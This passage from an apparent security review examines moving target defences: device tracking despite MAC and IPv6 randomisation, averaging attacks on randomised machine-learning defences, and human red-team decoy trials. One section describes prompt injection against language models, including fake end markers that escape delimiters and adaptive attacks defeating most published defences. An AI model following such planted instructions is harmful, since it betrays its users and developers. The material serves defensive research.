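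Anderson and Mitchell find that the break-even number is higher when the attacker's operation is shorter, exploits are easier to get, changes are slower or detection is less likely. They confirmed the formula's results with a second model, but that model has the same assumptions, and neither uses data from real attacks.

The model may even be too favourable to the defender. It multiplies the number of installations by half the number of configurations to account for the attacker's wait for a suitable system. But the attacker installs nothing while waiting, so it's hard to see why the wait should add to the risk of detection in this way. Without that factor, the attacker in the example needs eight installations however many systems there are, and each extra configuration raises the attacker's chance of success, up to a limit of about 92%. The defender would then do better to run only the system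 that is hardest to exploit and put the effort into detecting intruders.

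## What stays the same when the system changes

Circumvention attacks succeed because they rely only on things the defender never changes. A defender can check whether a design is vulnerable to them by listing everything a particular attack needs and seeing which of those things the design changes.

Invariants also help an attacker who does need the current configuration. Suppose a server moves to a new network address but still sends the same unusual error page. An attacker who finds that page again knows it is the same server, so what they learned about its software at the old address still applies.

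The best measurements of this problem come from studies of phones and other devices that change their identifiers to avoid tracking. The device is the moving target, and the attacker is anyone who wants to recognise it again.

### Phones that change their Wi-Fi address

Every Wi-Fi radio has a permanent 48-bit hardware address, called a MAC address. A phone looking for a network keeps broadcasting short search messages, and these used to include that address. Anyone nearby with a receiver could track the phone, and receivers in some UK rubbish bins were used this way to study shoppers. Apple began putting random addresses in these messages in 2014, and other manufacturers gradually followed.

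The random addresses were unpredictable, but in 2016 Vanhoef, Matte and colleagues showed in *Why MAC Address Randomization is not Enough* that other parts of the messages could identify the phone. A search message also lists what the radio can do, such as the speeds it supports. They studied these lists in recordings of about 500 devices in a laboratory, 10,000 around a train station in Lyon and 160,000 in Rome. The lists provided between 5.5 and 7 bits of information about which device had sent a message, and about nine devices in ten never changed their list. Seven bits could divide the 10,000 devices in Lyon into 128 equal groups of about 80. The real groups were very uneven, because some devices had a unique list while some popular models shared one with hundreds of other devices.

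Vanhoef and colleagues told apart devices with the same list by using the sequence number, a counter that goes up by one with each message. On the phones they tested, the counter kept going when the address changed. If one address stops at message 812 and another with the same list starts at 813, both probably belong to one phone. They correctly tracked up to half of the devices for at least 20 minutes by using the lists and the counter together, treating a single wrong link as a failure.

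An important weakness of that test is its assumption that a phone's other fields stay the same when the phone randomises its address. The researchers needed permanent addresses to check their answers, so they used devices that weren't randomising and ignored the addresses while tracking.

Martin, Mayberry and colleagues (2017), in *A Study of MAC Address Randomization in Mobile Devices*, found that this often wasn't true. They recorded Wi-Fi traffic from 2015 to 2016 and collected 2.6 million different addresses, about 1.4 million of them random. Most Android phones sent a different list of features when they randomised their addresses, so matching the lists alone didn't work.

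But many of these phones sent some search messages with their real address in between those with random ones, and the sequence numbers continued across both. Turning on the screen or receiving a call made a phone send more messages with its real address. Martin and colleagues report defeating randomisation in about 96% of Android phones. They found no way to get an iPhone's real address just by listening to its search messages.

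The 96% mainly reflects how badly manufacturers had implemented the idea. Fenske, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Three Years Later*, explain that it includes phones that never randomised at all. They tested 160 phone models released between 2012 and 2020 and found that many of the flaws had gone. Nearly every phone running Android 10 or 11 randomised its address fully, and many newer phones also switched to a random sequence number whenever the address changed.

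The lists of features had not improved. Google had cut its list to three items to protect users' privacy, but hardly any other manufacturer sent exactly those three, so the short list identified the phone as one of Google's. Meanwhile, tracking methods have advanced. *Effectively Identifying Wi-Fi Devices through State Transitions* (2025) reports that patterns in how devices behave on Wi-Fi still identify them despite random addresses, and more accurately than the contents of search messages do.

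### Linking two identifiers across a change

A device can change every identifier it has and still be easy to follow if it changes them at different times. *Tracking Anonymized Bluetooth Devices* (Becker, Li and Starobinski, 2019) reports this problem in Windows 10 computers, which regularly announce themselves over Bluetooth. Each announcement contained a random address, which changed about every 16 minutes, and a string of random-looking data, which changed about once an hour. When one changed, the other usually stayed the same, so an observer could link the old announcements to the new ones.

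| Time | Address | Data | How an observer makes the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | A1 | D1 | |
| 10:16 | A2 | D1 | D1 hasn't changed, so A2 is the same device as A1 |
| 10:25 | A2 | D2 | A2 hasn't changed, so D2 is the same device as D1 |
| 10:32 | A3 | D2 | D2 hasn't changed, so A3 is the same device as A2 |

The announcements at 10:00 and 10:32 have no values in common, but the observer can still connect them through the ones in between. If the device had changed both values at 10:16, the observer would have seen A1 with D1 and then A2 with D2, with no shared value to link them.

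Becker and colleagues followed one Windows computer through 12 address changes in almost four hours. Their longest run lasted 11.2 hours, and they see no clear upper limit as long as the computer stays on and within range. Apple devices usually changed their identifiers together, but not always, and the longest run on one was 53 minutes. The two Android phones they tested were immune because they didn't broadcast their presence continuously. The test was small and used the researchers' own devices, with only four Windows computers, but all four behaved the same way.

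They reported the problem to Microsoft and Apple in November 2018 and recommended changing both identifiers at once. Until then, Windows users could break the chain by disabling and re-enabling the Bluetooth device in Device Manager, which reset both values. Turning Bluetooth off and on in Settings only paused the announcements.

Simultaneous changes don't help if an observer can work out a new value from the old one. *Address randomization* (Cunche, 2019) gives Wi-Fi sequence numbers as an example. *Handoff All Your Privacy* (2019) reports that Apple's Bluetooth messages also contained predictable sequence numbers, which could reveal a device after its address had changed.

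Timing can also reveal which device is which. Suppose every device changes all its identifiers once every 16 minutes, at a moment unrelated to when the others change. When one device's old identifiers disappear, an observer looks for new ones that appear within a second. With ten other devices in range, there is a 98% chance that none of them changes in the same two-second window, so the observer can link the old identity to the new one even though they share no identifier. With 1,000 others, the chance falls to about 12%. Devices would be harder to track if they all changed together. If 11 devices changed at the same instant, the observer would have to guess which new identity belonged to which device, and would be right about a particular device only one time in 11.

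Even then, the observer may be able to use position. If the receiver can tell roughly where each signal comes from, a device that disappears from a desk and one that appears there are probably the same.

### Home internet addresses

Under IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, each address has two halves. The internet provider gives each home a prefix, and each device in the home adds its own suffix. Modern phones and computers choose random suffixes and change them often. Some providers also give each home a new prefix every day, so both halves change.

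Many home routers, however, use an older method that derives the suffix from the router's permanent hardware address. In *Follow the Scent*, Rye, Beverly and claffy (2021) probed 844 million addresses a day for 44 days. They received answers from 110 million different router addresses of this kind, but these contained only 9 million different suffixes, because the same routers kept reappearing under new prefixes.

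An attacker who knows the suffix still has to find the new prefix. Searching a provider's whole address range one address at a time could take 2^96 probes, which is too many to send. But the attacker can probe each home's block just once, because a router answers for any address in its block. Providers also tend to move each customer within a small part of their range. In one example, this left 2^18 blocks to try, or about 131,000 probes on average. At 10,000 probes a second, the search takes 13 seconds, and the home keeps its new prefix for the rest of the day. In a case study of real devices, Rye and colleagues linked traffic across changes with 60% to 90% accuracy.

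At least one manufacturer changed its routers' default setting after the problem was reported. But replacing the router's suffix isn't enough if another device in the home has a fixed one. Saidi, Gasser and Smaragdakis (2022), in *One Bad Apple Can Spoil Your IPv6 Privacy*, studied a European provider with more than 15 million lines, which gives customers new prefixes every 24 hours by default. In about 19% of the prefixes they saw, at least one device in the home had a fixed suffix.

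Suppose a laptop with a random suffix and a smart TV with a fixed one share a home's prefix. When the prefix changes, a website that both devices contact can recognise the TV by its suffix and link the laptop under the same prefix to the same household. The laptop's random suffix doesn't prevent this, and its owner may not know that the TV is the cause. Saidi and colleagues estimate that outside companies could track up to 17% of the provider's lines in this way. More than 90% of the homes with both kinds of device had only one or two with a fixed suffix.

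### The same flaw at a new address

Suppose a company moves its payroll website to a new network address every minute. An attacker working through an old list of addresses will miss it, but an attacker who types in the website's name gets the current address from the name service, just as an employee does. If the login page has a flaw, it is still there at the new address. The page also still accepts an employee's reused password that criminals have already stolen from another site.

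In these cases the attacker never had to discover the address, so changing it more often or choosing it from a larger range makes no difference. Address changes help mainly against attackers who find their targets by scanning, and even they may recognise a server they have seen before. For example, if a server uses the same digital certificate to prove its identity to customers after every move, the attacker can use that certificate to identify it too.

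Platforms share a lot of code, so a flaw can remain when a defender changes the whole platform, even though this replaces the software as well as the address. Suppose a defender chooses at random among eight platforms, which gives 3 bits of entropy. If six of them include the same flawed library, a single exploit for it works 75% of the time without the attacker knowing which platform is running. If all eight include it, the exploit always works, and the entropy gives no protection against this attack. A schedule that maximises the differences between successive platforms helps only if the flaw is in a part that differs.

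It can be hard to tell which parts are shared. Martin and colleagues found that every phone they tested, regardless of manufacturer or operating system, answered a certain low-level Wi-Fi message sent to its real hardware address, even while using random addresses for everything else. Someone who already knew a phone's real address could therefore check whether the phone was nearby. The researchers concluded that the cause lay in the Wi-Fi chips, below the operating system, and that a software update probably couldn't fix it. By the time of the 2021 study, newer Apple and Samsung phones no longer answered, but some LG and Motorola models released in 2019 still did.

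Home routers are even more alike. In more than half of the 87 networks that Rye and colleagues studied, a single manufacturer had made over 90% of the routers they found, and at one German provider the figure was 99.98%. Giving that provider's customers new addresses every day would do little to protect them from a flaw in the manufacturer's software, because an attacker who tried any address with a router behind it would almost certainly reach a vulnerable one.

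### What legitimate users need

A defender can often remove a particular invariant, for instance by resetting a counter or replacing a fixed suffix. But something has to stay recognisable, or legitimate users couldn't use the system either. Mishra et al. point out in *Fingerprinting connected Wi-Fi devices using per-network MAC addresses* that a phone has to keep one address while it is connected so that the network can send it replies. Often it has to keep the address for longer. A mailing-list post, *Insufficient MAC randomization*, gives the example of a hotel guest who doesn't want to pay for the Wi-Fi again every time their laptop changes its address.

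Phones and laptops now deal with this by keeping a separate random address for each network. Windows calculates it from the network's name, the real hardware address and a 256-bit secret. A laptop uses the same address at the office every day and a different one at a café, but neither network's operator can work out the real address without the secret. Some older Android phones sent an identifier calculated from the real address by a public formula with no secret. Martin and colleagues recovered the real address from it for 3,187 of 3,188 phones, using a table prepared in advance.

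Using a separate address for each network limits who can recognise a device, but an attacker can pretend to be a network the device trusts. Vanhoef and colleagues set up fake hotspots with five network names, and 17.4% of devices revealed their real address by trying to connect. Android 10 and iOS 14 use random addresses for connections too, so a fake hotspot would no longer get the real one. But Fenske and colleagues warn that an attacker can easily get a phone to connect to a network name it has used before. The phone then presents the address it keeps for that name, and the attacker can use that address to recognise the phone whenever it uses the genuine network.

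Bluetooth has a better solution, in which two paired devices can exchange a key that lets them recognise each other's random addresses, which mean nothing to anyone else. The stable element is then a secret instead of something the device broadcasts. But both devices have to use the key. Microsoft's Surface Pen sent out its tablet's permanent address whenever someone pressed the pen's button, so anyone listening could learn an address that the tablet never broadcast.

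A company that keeps changing its servers' addresses can give the current ones only to employees who have logged in. This keeps out strangers, including those who know exactly how the addresses change. But an attacker who has stolen an employee's password, or taken over their laptop, receives each new address as soon as the employee does. The protection then depends on how hard it is to impersonate an employee, and faster or more random changes can't make that harder. The company can cancel the stolen login, but it first has to find out which one the attacker is using.

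## Averaging over the randomness: defences of machine-learning models

Sometimes an attacker doesn't need to know the current configuration, because one action works under most configurations. The clearest record of this is in machine learning, where researchers have published many randomised defences and others have tried to break them, knowing exactly how they worked.

Most of this work concerns adversarial inputs. For an image classifier, an adversarial input is a picture that the classifier labels wrongly, even though it looks almost identical to one the classifier labels correctly. In a typical test, the attacker can change each colour value by up to 3% of its range.

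The attacker usually finds the changes by calculating a gradient, which shows how the classifier's error would grow or shrink if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. The attacker nudges every pixel in the direction that increases the error, then repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. Calculating the gradient requires a copy of the classifier. In the strictest tests, the attacker has one and, as Kerckhoffs' principle suggests, also knows the probabilities behind the defender's random choices, but not their outcomes.

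Randomness disrupts the attacker's calculation. One defence from 2018 enlarged each image by a small random amount and placed it at a random position in a slightly larger frame. This gave 12,528 combinations of size and position, or about 13.6 bits of entropy, and a change that fooled the classifier under one combination could fail under another.

### Expectation over transformation

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, attacked such defences with a method called expectation over transformation. The attacker stops trying to beat one draw and looks for the change that does best on average over all of them. If x is the image, δ the change, t the random transformation and L the classifier's error, the attacker chooses δ to maximise

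E[L(t(x + δ))]

where E means the average over t. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. The attacker can therefore draw some transformations at random, calculate the gradient under each and take the mean.

Suppose the true gradient for one pixel is +1, but single draws vary around that value with a standard deviation of 5. If the noise follows a bell curve, one draw gives the right direction only 58% of the time. The errors in independent draws partly cancel, so the mean of n draws has a standard deviation of 5/√n. With 100 draws this falls to 0.5, and the attacker gets the direction right 98% of the time.

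The attacker does this sampling on their own copy of the classifier, so the defender sees none of it. The samples stay valid when the defender draws again, because they describe the policy, which hasn't changed.

Adding configurations protects less against averaging than against guessing. An attacker needs no more samples against a defence with 12 million combinations than against one with 12,528 if the gradients vary by the same amount. Making the gradients vary more does increase the number of samples needed, and doubling the noise quadruples it. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) found this pattern in practice. Adaptive attacks defeated all three defences it tested, but more randomness meant more effort for the attacker. Athalye and colleagues don't accept extra computing time as robustness, arguing that a defence is no stronger if an attack takes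 ten seconds instead of one.

Averaging can only find an input that works across the draws if there is one.

### How randomised defences fared

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018. Seven relied on making gradients hard to use, some through randomness. Their new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially.

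The designers of the resizing defence tested it against an attack on a small set of fixed combinations, which left the classifier 32.8% accurate. They dismissed an attack on many more combinations as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues used expectation over transformation to cut the accuracy to zero, even when they counted an attack as successful only if it worked ten times out of ten. Another defence randomly switched off parts of the network, and averaging ten draws per step was enough to beat it.

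Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all 13 defences they studied in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, although nearly all the designers had already tried adaptive attacks of their own. The table gives the share of attacked images that the classifier still labelled correctly under some of the randomised defences from both studies. The tests used different images and limits, so the figures are mainly useful for comparison within each row.

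| Defence | In the designers' tests | After the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| Random removal or replacement of parts of the image | Over 60% | 0% |
| ME-Net, which drops random pixels and reconstructs the image | 35% | 15% |
| Mixup Inference, which blends the image with random others | About 57% | 43.9% |

The attack on ME-Net averaged over 40 random draws at each step. Mixup Inference still scored 43.9%, but the underlying classifier scored 42.5% without it, so the random blending contributed almost nothing.

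Averaging alone isn't always enough to defeat a randomised defence, but a defence that survives one attack may still fail against a stronger one. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) reports that BaRT, a defence that applies many image transformations in random order, was still 29% accurate against a customised attack. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) studied a defence of the same type. Ordinary expectation over transformation reduced its accuracy by 19%, which might have passed for robustness, but their stronger attack reduced it by 83%.

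Defences haven't improved much since then. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no defence yet combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness for the models that companies deploy.

### Trying the same input again

Some randomised defences resist adaptive attacks to a useful degree, but the randomness may not be the reason. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) took three defences that add random noise to an image and made them use the same noise every time. Two were about as robust as before. Accuracy fell from 88% to 67% for the third, which cleans up the noisy image with an image-generating model. Alternating between two noise patterns raised it to 83%, and three patterns did as well as new random noise each time.

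Fresh randomness also lets an attacker resubmit the same input until the classifier makes a mistake. If a classifier labels a given input correctly with probability p each time, it does so N times in a row with probability p^N. If p is 99%, an attacker who submits the input 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one mistake. A classifier with fixed noise gives the same answer every time, so repeating the input gains nothing. Tramèr and colleagues found one randomised classifier so erratic that it mislabelled even unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time.

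Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that randomness helps against attackers who have no copy of the model and must learn from its outputs. These attackers have to query the model for every sample, so the 100 draws in the earlier calculation become 100 queries that the defender could notice.

### A guarantee that doesn't need a secret

Randomised smoothing, one of the three defences Lucas and colleagues tested, uses randomness for a different purpose. The defender makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer, in effect averaging over the noise before the attacker can.

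Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that a small enough change to the image can't alter the result. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, the winning label gets a share p₁ of the votes and the runner-up gets p₂. The result is then safe against any change smaller than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and votes of 90% and 10%, R is about 0.64. The proof works because a small change to the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The new cloud mostly overlaps the old one, so the vote can't swing far.

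This guarantee holds for every attack within the limit, including those not yet invented, even if the attacker knows the network and the noise level. The defender has to estimate the vote shares from a finite number of copies, so in practice the guarantee holds only with high probability.

The limit is rather small, though. On ImageNet, a large standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee correct answers for 49% of images against changes of size 0.5. Size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with colour values running from 0 to 1. A change of size 0.5 spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image alters each value by about a third of one brightness level out of 255. Changing every value by 3%, as in the attacks on other defences, would be about 24 times this limit.

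More noise can extend the guarantee, but it also makes the classifier less accurate. Smoothing is also slow, because each answer requires many classifications. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes smoothing as the strongest certification method and speed as its main weakness.

### Rotating among models

A defender can also keep several models and choose one at random for each query. This applies the minimax argument to classifiers, and it requires models with different weaknesses. *Moving Target Defense for Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (2019) points out that an earlier scheme of this type chose among only three to six models, and that the attacker knew all of them and might find one input that misleads every one.

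Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when choosing between two classifiers at random is better than always using the stronger one. Let a and b be the shares of images on which an attacker can fool each classifier. Let r be the share on which the attacker can fool either one, but never both with the same change. Random choice helps only if r is greater than the difference between a and b. The best odds are then 50:50, and the attacker's success rate is

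(a + b − r) / 2

Suppose the attacker can fool each classifier on 60% of images. If r is 40%, random choice reduces the attacker's success rate from 60% to 40%. If r is only 10%, the rate is 55%. The rate can't fall below 30%, because the attacker can always aim at one classifier and hope that it is chosen. If the attacker can fool one classifier on 30% of images and the other on 60%, r can't exceed 30%, so random choice can't beat the better classifier alone and the defender should just use that one.

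In practice r tends to be small, because changes that fool one model often fool others. *Morphence-2.0* (2022), which describes a defence that replaces its whole pool of models after a set number of queries, acknowledges that this usually happens when all the models come from the same base model. Dbouk and Shanbhag did train a rotating pool that was about as robust as the best fixed defences but needed much less computing power, since only one model runs per query.

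In *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, Rashid and Such (2023) tested four moving target defences for malware detectors. Their attackers altered malware so that the detector would classify it as harmless, and didn't know that the detector was a moving target.

One attacker trained several models to imitate the detector and submitted only samples that fooled most of them. Up to 96% of those samples also fooled the real detector on two collections of Android apps, and up to 42% did on Windows programs, where the attacker could make fewer kinds of change. Another attack adjusted each sample according to the detector's answers. It did better on Windows, reaching up to 91%, and got past most defences in fewer than 150 queries.

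Some of the defences hardly varied their models. One made new models only when the system was idle, and the calculated best policy for another was to use a single model all the time. Against three of the four defences, a sample that worked once also worked in all 100 repeat attempts.

The first version of Morphence did move, by replacing its models after a set number of queries. Rashid and Such submitted the same sample thousands of times, watched for changes in the answer and inferred that the limit was about 1,000 queries. An attack that needs 150 queries fits between two changes, and the attacker can choose when to start it.

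StratDef, which mixes different types of model and chooses among them for each prediction, held up best of the four. On one Android dataset, fewer than 1% of the samples from the imitation attack got through. It was weaker when the attacker knew its training data and could also adjust samples based on its predictions. A fixed group of models that flagged a sample if any member did was also hard to evade, because a single input has to defeat them all, as it does when differing copies of a program run side by side. However, this group raised far more false alarms.

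Rotation therefore helps when no single input works across most of the pool and the attacker can't keep trying unnoticed. As with rotating platforms, an attacker who can repeat the attempt will soon succeed. But if a defender has two models with no shared weakness and investigates every failed attempt, an attacker who targets one of them has an even chance of being exposed on the first attempt. Rashid and Such recommend using very different types of model, changing them at times that don't depend on users' queries, and monitoring those queries for signs of an attack, since changing models doesn't by itself reveal one.

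### Varying the prompt

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have a similar problem called prompt injection. An attacker plants instructions in text the model processes, such as a web page, and the model follows them instead of doing its assigned task. Developers often put markers around untrusted text and tell the model to ignore any instructions inside, but an attacker who knows the markers can insert a fake end marker and put instructions after it.

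*To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues, 2025) proposes choosing the markers at random for each request. In its tests, between 1.8% and 8.2% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. The 1,200 attacks were based on 12 known methods, so these figures are weak evidence of how the defence would perform against an attack designed for it.

Their own formula shows how little the randomness can do against such an attacker. With n possible markers, and a probability q that an attack works despite a wrong guess, the overall success rate is

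1/n + (1 − 1/n) × q

With 100 markers and q = 5%, this is 5.95%. Correct guesses account for one percentage point, and the rest comes from attacks that work without a correct guess. A million markers would only reduce the total to 5%. An attacker who averages over the markers would be trying to raise q. *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (2026) adds that an attacker might get the model to reveal a marker and then reuse it, and proposes generating a new one for each request. That would prevent the reuse, but q would remain the main risk.

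Adaptive tests suggest that q can be very high. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to make a model break its rules. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Against Spotlighting, which uses special markers to separate trusted text from the rest, the success rate rose from as little as 1% with a standard set of attacks to over 95% with the new ones.

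The study didn't test rotation, but one of the defences, MELON, depends on a secret. It runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a hidden one. If the model takes the same actions anyway, they probably came from planted instructions. An automated attack with no knowledge of MELON succeeded 76% of the time, and one with full knowledge succeeded 95% of the time. Changing the hidden request unpredictably could therefore lower the informed attacker's success rate by at most 19 percentage points.

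Some randomised defences of language models have done better. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a strong attack reduced most fixed defences to nearly 0% robustness, while several that randomly hid or replaced parts of the text stayed above 60%. But the attack handles randomness poorly, so according to the paper the true robustness of these defences is probably quite low. The paper calls for provable guarantees like those from smoothing.

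A fixed check outside the model may be more dependable. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine ways of keeping secrets against an AI attacker that learned from its failures, in more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held used ordinary program code to check each response before the user saw it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

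## Tests on human attackers: does uncertainty itself slow them?

The attackers who averaged over a defence's randomness could practise in private on their own copy of it, but someone breaking into an unfamiliar company network usually can't. They have to act on what they see of the network, so uncertainty might slow them down even if they know exactly what the defender is doing.

Suppose a network has 50 real machines and 50 identical-looking decoys. An attacker who knows these numbers still doesn't know which machines are real, so about half the attempts are wasted. After a failure, the attacker can't tell whether the machine was fake, the exploit was faulty or the defender had fixed the flaw. Finding out takes more time and risks discovery, because a decoy can raise the alarm. An attacker who tries five machines at random has only about a 3% chance of avoiding every decoy.

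Here the attacker knows how the defender randomises but not the outcome, as Kerckhoffs' principle assumes. A moving target might hinder the attacker in a similar way, since a failed exploit could mean that the target has changed. But nearly all the experiments with people have tested decoys.

### The Tularosa study

In the largest of these experiments, *The Tularosa Study*, Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues recruited more than 130 red-teamers, professionals who attack organisations' systems to test them. Each worked alone for a day on an identical copy of a simulated company network with 50 real machines. For some participants, the researchers added 50 decoys that answered scans almost exactly as real machines did but couldn't be broken into. They also told some participants, both with and without decoys, that "There may be deception on the network", which produced four groups.

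The participants had to gather as much information as they could about valuable targets and report it to an imaginary team that would continue the attack. The researchers recorded the participants' keystrokes, screens, network traffic and messages.

*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analysed results for 123 of the participants. One measure was the use of EternalBlue, a well-known Windows exploit that worked on several of the real machines.

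| | No decoys, no warning | Warning only | Decoys only | Decoys and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Successful exploits reported, average | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| EternalBlue alerts on real machines, average | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |
| Participants who took valuable files | 9 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The decoys clearly hindered participants. Those who faced them sent 25% less data to real machines and typed 17% fewer keystrokes. All of them set off a decoy alert before they reported breaking into a real machine. Only one participant correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for decoys, complaining that "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot."

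Decoys received 52% of the commands that included a machine's address. Decoys made up half the network, so the attackers did about as well as if they had picked targets at random.

Some of the individual results are weak. The difference in how many people took files narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). Ferguson-Walter and colleagues also made many comparisons and left out most of the non-significant ones, so a few of the reported differences may be due to chance. But the measures of progress mostly point the same way, and it's hard to explain them all by chance.

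The implications for moving targets are less clear, because giving a server a new address doesn't add anything to investigate. The decoys doubled the number of machines to investigate, and 50 extra real machines would also have spread the attackers' effort more thinly.

### Does a warning slow attackers down?

Participants who were warned about decoys aimed Metasploit, a common attack tool, at an average of 3.4 decoys, compared with 1.7 for participants who faced decoys without a warning. Warned participants also took longer to first aim it at a real machine (175 minutes compared with 129), though this difference wasn't quite significant (p = 0.072).

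Ferguson-Walter and colleagues conclude that decoys may work better when attackers know about them. They suggest that participants who couldn't pick out the decoys used up time looking for them that they could have spent on real targets. One participant wrote, "I think I wasted a lot of time looking for the deception." This contradicts the common view that deception has to stay secret to work.

Other results fit this explanation less well. Warned participants set off their first decoy alert after 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for unwarned ones, so the warning didn't make them hesitate at the start. Only 11 warned participants tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 unwarned ones. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues take this as a sign that the warned group made less progress. It could also mean that warned attackers were less willing to commit to a machine they doubted,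 which would be a sensible response to the warning.

The best test of whether uncertainty alone slows attackers is the group that got a warning but no decoys, and the study found no statistically significant effect in that group. These participants reported fewer successful exploits than the control group (4.8 compared with 8.4), so the warning may have had an effect that the study was too small to confirm. But they set off almost exactly the same number of EternalBlue alerts as the control group. Some of them blamed deception that didn't exist, including one who reported that the network "was filled with deception".

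Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suspect that the simulated network was too tidy. On a real network, attackers run into old software, odd settings and users' errors, any of which a suspicious person could mistake for a trap. The researchers raised this concern in the original paper on the study, before they analysed the attackers' progress, but it still needs its own test.

What participants saw on the network seems to have affected them more than the warning did. In the original paper, Ferguson-Walter and colleagues rated from 1 to 5 how strongly participants believed deception was present. The average was 3.60 with decoys and 2.19 without. Warned participants averaged 3.21 and unwarned ones 2.58, but the difference wasn't significant.

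### The same team, four times

A smaller pilot study comes closer to testing what attackers learn with experience. An established three-person red team attacked a working research network four times, roughly six months apart (Ferguson-Walter, 2022, *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception*).

The first time, nobody told the team about the decoys. The decoys made up 19% of the machines but received 83% of the exploits, because the team targeted the machines that looked most vulnerable. When exploits failed, the team blamed its own typing or its tools.

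Before the second attack, the researchers told the team that it had fallen for decoys. The team became more cautious and switched its targets from Windows XP machines to Windows 7 machines, but both kinds included decoys.

The researchers gave the same warning before the third attack but removed all the decoys. The attacking team spent a lot of time looking for them, confidently labelled some real machines as fakes, and never worked out that there were none. This is probably the best evidence that uncertainty alone can slow an attacker. But it comes from a single team that decoys had already fooled, and there was no unwarned team for comparison.

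For the fourth attack, the team received the decoy system's user guide and marketing material. It still found the decoys harder to identify than it expected. But it now knew what triggered an alert, and it avoided detection by returning to slower, older methods and sending no packets on the network.

Learning how the defence worked therefore got the team past the alarm but slowed them down. Ferguson-Walter considers the delay a benefit to defenders, who can use the extra time to find the intruder. But they need another way to detect an intruder who no longer sets off the decoys, or the delay only postpones the attack.

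Tularosa participants also attacked a second, similar network the next day. None of them got a warning this time. The researchers removed the decoys for those who had faced them and added decoys for the control group. This could show whether suspicion persists after the deception ends, but in January 2022 Ferguson-Walter was still analysing the data.

Even two days is short, since over half of the participants said their usual jobs last a week or more. Participants also faced no live defenders and no consequences for getting caught, so they may have been less careful than real intruders. An attacker with a month to spend could lose a day to decoys and still have weeks left. Even on the first day, two of the 30 participants who faced both decoys and a warning took valuable files.

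### Overlooking a real weakness

Uncertainty might also make attackers miss an opportunity. *Honeyquest* (Kahlhofer, Achleitner and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a questionnaire that researchers have since also given to AI models. The 47 participants, 35 security professionals and 12 people who play in hacking competitions, read short pieces of text that an attacker might see, such as a list of files or a web server's reply. They knew that some of the texts contained traps, and they marked the lines they would exploit and the lines they thought were traps.

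When a text contained a trap, participants tried to exploit it in 37% of their answers and recognised it as a trap in 15%. To measure distraction, Kahlhofer and colleagues showed the same person two versions of a text with a real weakness, one of which also had a trap. Across 216 such pairs of answers, participants marked the real weakness 87 times without the trap (about 40%) and 68 times with it (about 31%), a relative reduction of 22%.

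The overall reduction was statistically significant, but the test covered only five kinds of trap, and only two had a significant effect on their own. These were a line that appeared to reveal an internal server's address and a fake developer access token. The test also treated the 216 pairs as independent even though they came from at most 47 people, which probably made the result look more certain than it was.

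The study supports the fairly narrow claim that a false clue can draw attention away from a real one even when people expect false clues. The median answer took 19 seconds, and participants couldn't try anything out. A real attacker who missed the weakness at first could come back to it. The texts also didn't change while people read them, and a moving target that only makes old information out of date doesn't add false clues.

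### Trials of systems that move

Controlled trials in which people attack a continuously changing system seem to be very rare, although researchers have long tested the idea. *Dynamic approaches to thwart adversary intelligence gathering* (Kewley, Fink and colleagues, 2001) describes two tests for DARPA of a network that kept changing the addresses and port numbers in its traffic. Many later tests use automated attackers. For example, *Automated Effectiveness Evaluation of Moving Target Defenses* reports tests of two changing networks against a data-stealing attack that spread by itself. To find out how quickly an attacker could learn a pattern of changing addresses, Sandia National Laboratories worked with Purdue University to test the defence against machine learning, according to Sandia Lab News (2023).

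An earlier Sandia test involved a red team only indirectly. In *Empirical Assessment of Network-based Moving Target Defense Approaches*, Van Leeuwen, Stout and Urias built a virtual company network and ran a scripted attack on it, based on real attacks that Sandia's red-teamers had recreated. They ran the attack once with fixed addresses and once with addresses that kept changing at random.

| Step | Fixed addresses | Changing addresses |
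|---|---|---|
| Scan the network | Succeeded | Failed |
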